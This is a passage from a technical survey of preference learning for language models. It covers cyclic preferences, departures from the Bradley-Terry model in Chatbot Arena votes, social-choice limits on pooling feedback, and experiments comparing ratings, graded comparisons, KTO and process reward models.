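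The totals can form a cycle even when no one has circular preferences. Suppose a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The same can happen with one person's choices if their ranking changes from day to day. *Transitivity of preferences* reconsiders Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concludes that there is no clear evidence of circular preferences in individuals.

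A mixture of people with consistent rankings can't produce every cycle, however. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. In the 80% cycle they add up to 240%, so at least 40% of the people would have to have cyclic preferences themselves.

Some experiments do find this. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox of probability. Suppose the first of three lotteries is equally likely to pay 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first is more likely than not to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that is likelier to pay more will choose in a cycle. With lotteries of this kind, cycles could be the most common pattern, even after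 they considered explanations based on random error.

People might prefer chatbot answer A to B, B to C and C to A if they judged the first pair on accuracy, the second on tone and the third on length. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles like this from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on four qualities, by changing which quality decides each pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar construction. Both papers show that more flexible preference models can learn cycles, but the researchers built these cycles themselves and did not observe them in human choices.

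*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that AI judges' preferences between long answers formed a cycle of three (A over B, B over C, C over A) 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Coin flips would give 25%. There is no matching figure for people, and any noisy judge can be expected to produce occasional cycles when answers are close. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists near ties, subjective tasks and disagreement between groups of annotators as common sources of cycles in preference data.

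### How large the violations are

Chatbot Arena has enough repeated comparisons to measure departures from the Bradley-Terry model in human votes. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley-Terry was exactly true. The excess is statistically significant but tiny. After a correction for sampling noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The best scores for the 80% cycle lose 0.28 bits per vote, about 200 times as much.

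*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that votes between related chatbots are more one-sided than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%. On the log-odds scale, votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as one-sided as predicted, between sizes of one generation 1.26 times, and between other models from the same company 1.12 times.

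Thurstone's 1927 law allows for this effect through its correlation term. If two answers share most of their quirks, a voter's reaction to those quirks affects both impressions equally and cancels out, so a small real difference decides the vote. A correlation of 0.47 between the impressions would produce the factor of 1.37, if impressions of answers from unrelated models are uncorrelated. Xing's theory of limited attention doesn't explain this result so easily, because we would expect people with limited attention to overlook the differences between near-copies.

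The violations hardly affect the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for them, no chatbot moved by more than 8 Elo points, and no two related models switched order. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so these votes largely determine the scores. The correction matters mainly to a company that wants to know how often its new model beats its old one, and direct votes between the two measure that better.

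These results are for chatbots averaged over many prompts and voters, and averaging can create violations that don't exist for any single prompt. Reward models score individual responses, and the two being compared are often samples from the same policy, which resemble each other even more than related chatbots do. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Judgements between summaries from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as the model predicted, but the effect wasn't clear in the training data alone. If it is real, the fitted reward gaps between similar responses are too large relative to those between dissimilar ones. Among similar responses, a factor of 1.17 would change the optimal policy about as much as weakening the KL penalty by 15%.

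## Theory: strength of preference and disagreement between people

A comparison shows which response is better, but not how much the difference matters. Developers need that information when training improves some responses but makes others worse.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum compare two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units on each. Overall, A is better by 99.6 units, but it wins only one of the three comparisons.

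Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better response on one. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their datasets would be identical, so any method would give them both the same model, and one developer would get the wrong model. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

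If one model could give the best answer to both prompts, both developers would want it, and comparisons would be enough. To show that training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs while training a model with DPO. For 27% of the prompts, the loss ended higher than it started. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because even a network of unlimited capacity would get worse at predicting unusual choices as it learned what annotators usually prefer.

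### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

The proof assumes that the better response always wins. If people are inconsistent in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the two developers would have different win rates, so a method could tell them apart.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that win rates are a poor measure of importance. An answer with an obvious spelling error loses nearly every time to the same answer without it, and dangerous medical advice loses nearly every time to sound advice. In their example, correcting the medical advice is worth 500 times as much as a small improvement. If the small improvement is a spelling correction that people prefer 99% of the time, its Bradley-Terry gap is 4.6, so the gap for the medical correction should be about 2,300. The odds of people choosing the sound advice would then be a number with nearly a thousand digits, which no dataset could distinguish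 from a million to one. As in Xing's model of attention, how consistently people choose depends partly on how easily they notice a difference, and trivial errors can be very easy to notice.

They also object that most datasets have only one comparison per pair. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can learn a win rate from many similar pairs, such as 1,000 pairs in which one answer has a spelling error.

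*ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to choose as a sign of how strong their preference is. In simulations, it recovered differences in utility better than the Bradley-Terry model. But people also spot spelling errors quickly, so a quick choice could reflect an easily noticed difference rather than a strong preference.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Researchers can also ask annotators how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum had annotators state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They then trained a policy by difference regression, which fits the gaps between DPO's implied scores to those amounts. They chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a rating of 5 doesn't mean a response is five times as good as one rated 1. Grades such as "much better" also record some of the strength,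 but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces them to a winner and a loser before training.

Five annotators made over 25,000 judgements of pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They said informally that stating a payment as well as choosing took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were broadly similar, but people may find it harder to put a price on a chatbot's answer than on a familiar product. In a small test of consistency, annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

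The model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with a 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained with ordinary DPO. This measure favours the payment-trained model, because its training minimised the same error. A DPO model could rank the improvements perfectly by importance and still have a large error if all its predicted gaps were twice as big as the payments. The researchers scaled the payments to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

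A small experiment gives better evidence. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, stated a payment for each difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so strength of preference seldom changed the choice, but when it did, training on payments usually favoured the model the annotator preferred. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the advantage of training on payments may be somewhat exaggerated.

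They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated data, using either the exact reward gaps from an existing reward model or only the winners. Training on the gaps led to a 50% higher average reward. But the same kind of reward model provided both the labels and the final scores, and its gaps had none of the noise in human payments. With the real payments, the results were much closer:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
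|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs in the right order | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| ArenaHard wins against GPT-4 | 3.80% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the model trained on payments does better on the pairs that matter most and worse on style. But both models order held-out pairs barely better than chance. The payment-trained model's result in the first row also ranged from 34% to 65% depending on the strength of the KL penalty. ArenaHard has 500 prompts, so if each is an independent contest, the difference of 2.1 points has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The theorem is sound, but these training runs are only weak evidence that payments lead to a better chatbot.

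### When people disagree

Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preferences as the target, so they don't need to weigh one person's interests against another's. Most developers pool judgements from many people. Suppose 51% of people prefer response A to B by 1 unit, and 49% prefer B to A by 10 units. If everyone chooses the response they prefer, A wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But B's average benefit is higher by

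$$0.49\times 10-0.51\times 1=4.39$$

units. More comparisons wouldn't reveal this, because each person has one vote regardless of how much they care.

When people choose inconsistently, their comparisons can reflect the strength of their preferences. Suppose 51% of people prefer A by 1 unit, 49% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with these units as score gaps. The first group chooses A only 73% of the time, while the second almost always chooses B. A therefore wins only 37% of comparisons, and B gets the higher score. But if everyone were more decisive, with gaps of 5 and 50, A would win 50.7% of comparisons and get the higher score.

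### Pooled comparisons as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each response any score. Under these conditions, responses with more wins score higher, as in Xing's example. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

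*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people prefer blue.

This result isn't necessarily wrong. Red has the highest average benefit if each step in a person's ranking is worth the same amount, but it may not if the three people who prefer blue hate red. The rankings alone don't distinguish these cases.

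Green also affects the result, although nobody ranks it first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Everyone ranks green directly below red, as they would a slightly worse copy of red. Adding a near-copy of one response can therefore change the winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that this matters for chatbots, whose responses to a prompt are often very similar.

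The Borda count gives people an incentive to lie, too. If the three people who prefer blue claimed to like green more than red, blue would have 6 points, green 5 and red 4, so blue would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count in terms of utility, meaning how much a response benefits a person. For each person, it replaces a response's utility with the share of responses that the person likes less, then averages these shares across people. This gives less weight to extreme utilities. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the wealthier students slightly but harms poorer students a great deal.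 However, the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The Borda order provably matches the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

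Pooling different instructions can cause the same problem. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, while a model trained on all the data did so for 25.1%. They then trained a model on all the data to estimate a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom of that range. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Comparisons can therefore contain some information about disagreement, but a single score per response discards it.

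### The worst-case loss in average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a population can lose when a developer learns from comparisons. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(b\,(u_A-u_B)\big)$$

The number $b$ measures how decisive people are and is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns. This definition assumes the worst possible population and unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

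If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(b)=\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Suppose $b$ is 4.6, so that people choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of cases. About 19% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Every pair then splits 50/50, so the comparisons give no clue that A is special. Yet A's average utility is 0.19, and that of every other response is 0.08.

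Each person in the minority cares ten times as much as each person in the majority, but their choice probability is only 4.3 times as far from 50%. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so strong preferences have less influence than their size justifies. As the majority's utility shrinks from 0.1 towards zero and the minority shrinks with it, the ratio of average utilities approaches $D(4.6)$, or about 2.34.

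Gölz and colleagues prove these bounds, where the last column requires the policy to stay within a set KL divergence of the reference model:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least $D(b)$ | at least $D(b)$ |
| Nash learning | $D(b)$ | $D(b)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | more than $D(b)$, at most $D(b)^2$ | can grow exponentially with $b$ |

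For large $b$, $D(b)$ is about $b/2$, while the distortion of RLHF and DPO without a KL limit is at least about $b$. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee because its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. This ensures that the policy's average utility is at least $1/D(b)$ of that rival's.

RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit because it may have to choose between responses that annotators rarely compared with each other. Suppose $b$ is again 4.6 and nearly all comparisons are against response C. For 96% of people, the utilities of A, B and C are 0.22, 0 and 1. For the other 4%, they are 0, 1 and 0. B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.6%, so B gets a higher score than A. But A's average utility is about five times B's, and A would beat B in 70% of direct comparisons. If the reference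 model almost never produces C, the KL limit practically rules out C, and RLHF chooses B.

This example requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the reference model usually gives. Developers often sample responses from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case. They show that the distortion can be unlimited for any $b$ if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other.

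A model can also do well on average but poorly for some groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that gives users different responses depending on which groups they belong to. The method's distortion bound approaches $D(b)$ for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows that response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

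The researchers tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison, then used the ratings to measure utility. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning. Nash learning therefore did worse on this measure than serving the four coffees equally often, which requires no learning and gave 1.12. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite $b$, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The losses were therefore much smaller than the worst case, though results from a choice between four coffees may not apply to chatbots.

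### Unanimous and majority preferences

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences, and some of its results use only rankings. The best known is Arrow's theorem from 1951. Suppose a method turns any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, puts A above B whenever everyone does, and decides the order of A and B only from how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, such a method always copies the ranking of one particular person.

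Other ranking methods can therefore avoid the kind of problem that green caused only by giving up one of the other conditions. They can also produce different results from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three established voting methods each put a different option first. The choice between methods depends on what the developer considers fair.

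*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two weaker conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. The Borda count satisfies the first condition but not the second. In the colour example, the majorities put blue first, then red, then green.

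Training can't set each response's score independently in a real reward model. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry training can violate both conditions, even if each person's preferences also follow a weighted sum of those features.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how training can override a unanimous preference. The table is a numerical version of the paper's simplest example, with one annotator who gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

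| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. C then scores below B, even though the annotator prefers C. With several annotators, the same error can occur without an explicit limit on the weights, because large score gaps increase the loss when annotators disagree, which limits the weights in a similar way.

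Pareto optimality can also fail for more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. The number of responses in their polynomial example grows with the degree, so the theorem doesn't show that a large reward model would fail on a particular dataset. They also prove, under further assumptions, that a weighted sum of features satisfies Pareto optimality if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to compare.

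Another option is to change how the scores are fitted. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that, on synthetic and real data, violated the conditions less often than Bradley-Terry training did. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions a proof by Xiao and colleagues that ordinary RLHF satisfies majority consistency when each pair has only one annotator. But the recorded majority is then that annotator's opinion, which most people may not share.

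### Can we compare utilities between people?

When we said that B was better on average in the example with 51% and 49%, we assumed that 10 units for one person are worth ten times as much as 1 unit for another. People's choices can't confirm this, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten wouldn't change which responses they prefer, or which gambles between responses.

This objection doesn't affect the argument about trading one prompt against another, because a single developer can say that a medical correction matters more than good spelling. But it does apply to how Whitfill and Slocum pool their five annotators. They divide each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation, citing a theorem that rescaling all of one person's rewards leaves that person's preferences unchanged. When several people's data are pooled, however, the scale determines how much influence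 each person has.

In the example with 51% and 49%, if we adjust everyone's utilities to have the same spread, the gaps of 1 and 10 units become equal, and A wins again. With only two responses, the adjusted ratings contain no more information than votes. With more responses, they still show which differences matter most to each person, but not who cares more overall.

Leaving the numbers unadjusted also causes problems. A rich person may offer more money for a trivial improvement than a poor person can for an important one. The students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant would probably offer the least. Rating scales don't depend on wealth, but some people use the extreme scores far more often than others, as the experts who rated aesthetic quality did. They may feel more strongly, or they may just use the scale differently.

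People can also exaggerate their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. By giving it a 0, this person lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to their own view. Using the median prevents this because it stays at 6 either way, but it also ignores how strongly the dissenter objects.

The distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone is equally decisive for a given gap in utility. Under these assumptions, consistent choices are a sign of strong preferences. In reality, a person may choose consistently because they read carefully, and someone who cares a great deal may choose inconsistently because the answers are hard to judge. If so, pooling comparisons gives more influence to careful readers, whether or not they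 have more at stake.

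## Experiments on models: training on comparisons against training on ratings

The theorems so far show when comparisons could produce a better model than ratings, but testing whether they do requires training models that differ only in the type of feedback. Few experiments achieve this, because changing the feedback usually also changes the loss, and often the amount of data or training time.

### Robots and Atari games

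Christiano and colleagues ran an early test in 2017. Their reward network normally learned from comparisons of short clips, but for the test they trained it to predict each clip's exact total reward, using squared error. A program produced both kinds of label from the reward built into each task, so no human judgement was involved. The test changed both the recorded information and the loss at the same time.

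On the simulated robots, with 700 labels and five runs per task, comparisons worked much better than the exact totals, even though the totals contain more information. Christiano and colleagues think the likely reason is that rewards vary greatly in size. With squared error, misjudging a clip worth 100 by 10% adds 100 to the loss, while the same percentage error on a clip worth 1 adds only 0.01. The network therefore learns mostly from the clips with the largest rewards.

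On the Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs per game, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better. The researchers had clipped the rewards in these games, so the network effectively had to predict only their sign. Comparisons lost their advantage where rewards no longer varied in size, as the explanation predicts. But robots and games differ in many other ways, so a more direct test would be to rescale the robots' rewards and repeat the regression. The explanation matters less for chatbots, because ratings from 1 to 5 can't vary much in size.

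### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference, which has both ratings and graded preferences for the same responses, comes closest to a matched test with human judgements of chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of judgement, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Annotators saw both responses whether they were rating or comparing them, so the study varied only the question they were asked, the answer recorded and the training loss.

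One Bradley-Terry model used only the winner. Two others also used the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, the three losses are

$$\underbrace{-\log\sigma(\Delta)}_{\text{winner only}}\qquad \underbrace{-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)}_{\text{margin}}\qquad \underbrace{-m\log\sigma(\Delta)}_{\text{scaled}}$$

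The margin loss pushes the winner's score to exceed the loser's by more than $m$, while the scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. If the winner of such a pair already scores 1 point higher than the loser, the order is right, but the standard loss is still 0.31, the margin loss (with $m = 3$) is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score.

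| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then winner only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled | 93.7 |

Each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the best regression model and the best model trained only on preferences are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The lower score for the winner-only loss fits this conclusion, but the margin loss also used the strength of preference and did no better.

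The training wasn't fully matched. Regression models went through their data twice and Bradley-Terry models only once, because a second pass made the Bradley-Terry models overfit. The regression models also took three times as much computing time. For every model, the researchers saved several versions during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which inflates all the results and makes the ranking depend partly on luck.

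Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result, 93.7. An extrapolation step, which moved the model's weights further in the direction of the second stage's changes, raised it to 94.1. The gain over ratings alone required both the preference question and its grades. The score was 92.9 when the researchers derived the second-stage pairs from the ratings instead, and 92.7 when they used only the winners and ignored the grades. But the gain is small, and the combined model had two sets of answers from every annotator to learn from. Retraining it without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark lowered its score from 93.7 to 93.3. Data cleaning mattered at least as much as the format, since keeping pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the combined model's score by a full point.

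A small test with DPO gives stronger evidence that the question matters. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on the preferences and another on winners derived from the helpfulness ratings. AlpacaEval, like ArenaHard, has an AI judge compare a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

| Policy | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| DPO on preferences | 40.4% | 52.8% |
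| DPO on converted ratings | 32.6% | 47.7% |

Both gaps between the DPO policies are larger than chance would normally produce, and the loss was the same, which suggests that the gaps came from the question annotators were asked. However, the two sets of pairs weren't identical, because about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings and so had no winner after conversion. Annotators also always stated their preference after rating, so they had already thought about both responses. And because conversion discards the distances between ratings, the test doesn't show how well ratings would have done with a loss that uses those distances.

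The strength of preference made almost no difference to the policy. The DPO versions of the three losses scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on ArenaHard, although scaling the loss had improved the reward model.

The combined model's score of 94.1 ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench in October 2024, but a harder successor, RewardBench 2, replaced that benchmark in 2025. The comparisons between training methods are still informative because all the models started from the same point.

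### Graded comparisons and ties

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives a theoretical reason for recording more than the winner. Let the label $Z$ be 1 if an annotator says A is better, 0 if B is better, and something in between for a weaker preference or a tie. With $\Delta$ now standing for A's score minus B's, the loss is

$$-Z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. The theory assumes that labels average 0.8 on any scale. With two levels, 80% of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so their variance is 0.16. If annotators can also label a tie as 0.5, then 60% of labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. On a five-level scale that includes 0.8, every label could be 0.8, with zero variance.

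The loss is linear in $Z$, so its expected value is the same in all three cases. With unlimited data, the scales therefore lead to the same scores, but the finer scales add less noise to a limited dataset. The paper formalizes this by proving that graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than two-level labels. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and it bounds the error on new data.

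Much depends on the assumption about averages. The paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. But annotators don't know what other people prefer. If they choose "slightly better" when 95% would agree with them, the labels are biased, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

The experiment varied only how much detail the labels recorded. The researchers used an existing reward model to compute a preference probability for each pair, then drew labels from that probability so that they satisfied the researchers' assumption. They trained two small models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, five times on each kind of label.

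| Labels | Llama 1B, similar pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, similar pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Graded labels made little difference on pairs like those in the training data. On RewardBench, adding a middle option raised the score by about 3.5 points, and going from three levels to five added less than one more. Part of this gain may be specific to the set-up, because the reward model that supplied the labels ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels pass on more of what it had learned. Human annotators would have to apply five grades consistently to provide the same benefit.

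In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on similar pairs rose by about a point for both models, no more than the variation between runs. Results on RewardBench were mixed. When every pair was a tie, accuracy was no better than guessing. A model trained only on ties can minimise the loss by giving every response the same score.

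Ties had a much clearer effect on overconfidence. Without ties, the Gemma model's loss against the exact probabilities was 6.48, although it ordered 94% of similar pairs correctly. With 25% ties, its loss was 0.60, slightly below the 0.69 that comes from predicting 50% for every pair. Overconfidence matters for RLHF because the optimal policy depends on the size of the score gaps. Wang and colleagues removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, but they could have trained on those pairs with this loss function by labeling them 0.5.

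### Learning from one response at a time

Developers can also avoid pairs during training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose a method that needs only single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In DPO, the losing response serves as the reference point for the winner. KTO uses one reference point $z$ for a whole batch of training examples, based on an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. With $s$ for DPO's implied score and equal weight on both kinds of label, the loss is

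$$\sigma(z-s)\ \text{ for a desirable response,}\qquad \sigma(s-z)\ \text{ for an undesirable one}$$

To compare KTO with DPO, the researchers split each preference pair for KTO, labelling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. The two methods therefore differed both in their loss and in whether the data recorded which responses belonged together. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset with KTO solved 53.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% when trained with DPO. When KTO training used only one response from each pair, halving the data, the model still solved 50.0%.

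The results for chat answers were closer. On the OpenAssistant dataset, an AI judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the dataset's own in 60.0% of cases. The figure was 65.2% for KTO with all the responses and 63.1% with one per prompt. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost four points either way, so they overlap.

DPO also gives much more weight than KTO to examples the model gets badly wrong. Suppose a model has a pair in the wrong order by a gap of 5. DPO's loss is about 5 and keeps growing with the gap, so the pair strongly influences training. KTO's loss can't exceed 1, and an example at the same distance on the wrong side of $z$ has about 150 times less influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving these examples less weight helps because many of them are mislabelled, although it could also make the model ignore hard examples that are correctly labelled.

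One KTO variant separates this effect from pairing. It still used single responses but had a logarithmic loss like DPO's. It solved 42.5% of the GSM8K problems. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 43.2%, against 44.1% for DPO and 52.6% for standard KTO. Most of KTO's advantage therefore seems to come from the shape of its loss, and little from using unpaired data.

These experiments show that training can succeed without a pairwise loss, but not that people can label single responses as accurately as they compare them, because every response labelled "desirable" had won a comparison. Even in the version with one response per prompt, the discarded response had helped to determine the label. And when Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses, the pairwise ones usually did better than the single-response ones for larger models.

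### Steps in a mathematical solution

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *rStar-Math* (Guan et al., 2025) obtains these scores automatically. A program explores many ways of continuing a solution. It raises a step's score, called its Q-value, when attempts that include the step reach the right answer and lowers it when they don't.

Guan and colleagues argue that these values can separate good steps from bad ones but can't reliably rank two correct steps. They take the two best candidates for the next step, which must lead to a correct answer, and the two worst, which must lead to a wrong one. They form four pairs from these candidates and train with the logistic loss instead of fitting the values by regression. Lee and colleagues cite this work as a case in which training on pairs gave higher accuracy than regression on Q-values.

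The method used no human judgements, and it changed both the recorded information and the loss. It also left out the candidates in the middle, whose values are hardest to trust. Regression on the same four candidates would show how much of the benefit came from this selection. The quality of the scores still matters when they are used to form pairs. The first reward model in *rStar-Math* relied on only eight attempts per problem, and a fixed policy guided by it solved 75.2% of the problems in a standard test. With the second, trained on more reliable values, the same policy solved 84.1%.

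Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, identify another possible advantage of pairs. In a widely used dataset of human-labelled steps, 73% of the steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually starts well. A model trained to label each step separately can therefore do well by approving too many steps, and one such model approved 69.3% of the incorrect ones. Their method, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect steps that follow the same beginning, lowers this figure to 47.1%.

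That improvement isn't due to the loss alone, because the method also expands about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 by using later steps in a solution as wrong answers to what should come next, and it introduces harder pairs gradually. In a simulation that better isolates the effect of the loss, Agrawal and colleagues trained identical networks on the same matched pairs, one with separate labels and one with the pairwise loss. The pairwise network was more accurate when the two steps were close in quality. An excess of correct steps can't explain this result, because every pair has one correct and one incorrect step. A shift common to both steps might explain it, as in the theory that shared errors cancel in a comparison.

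### Reward models that read both answers

Ordinary Bradley-Terry models learn from pairs but score one response at a time. Other reward models, like the preference model in Nash learning, take both responses as input. This design choice is separate from what annotators see. *PaTaRM* (2025) distinguishes these two designs from a third, in which a language model writes an assessment of a single response and then scores that response.

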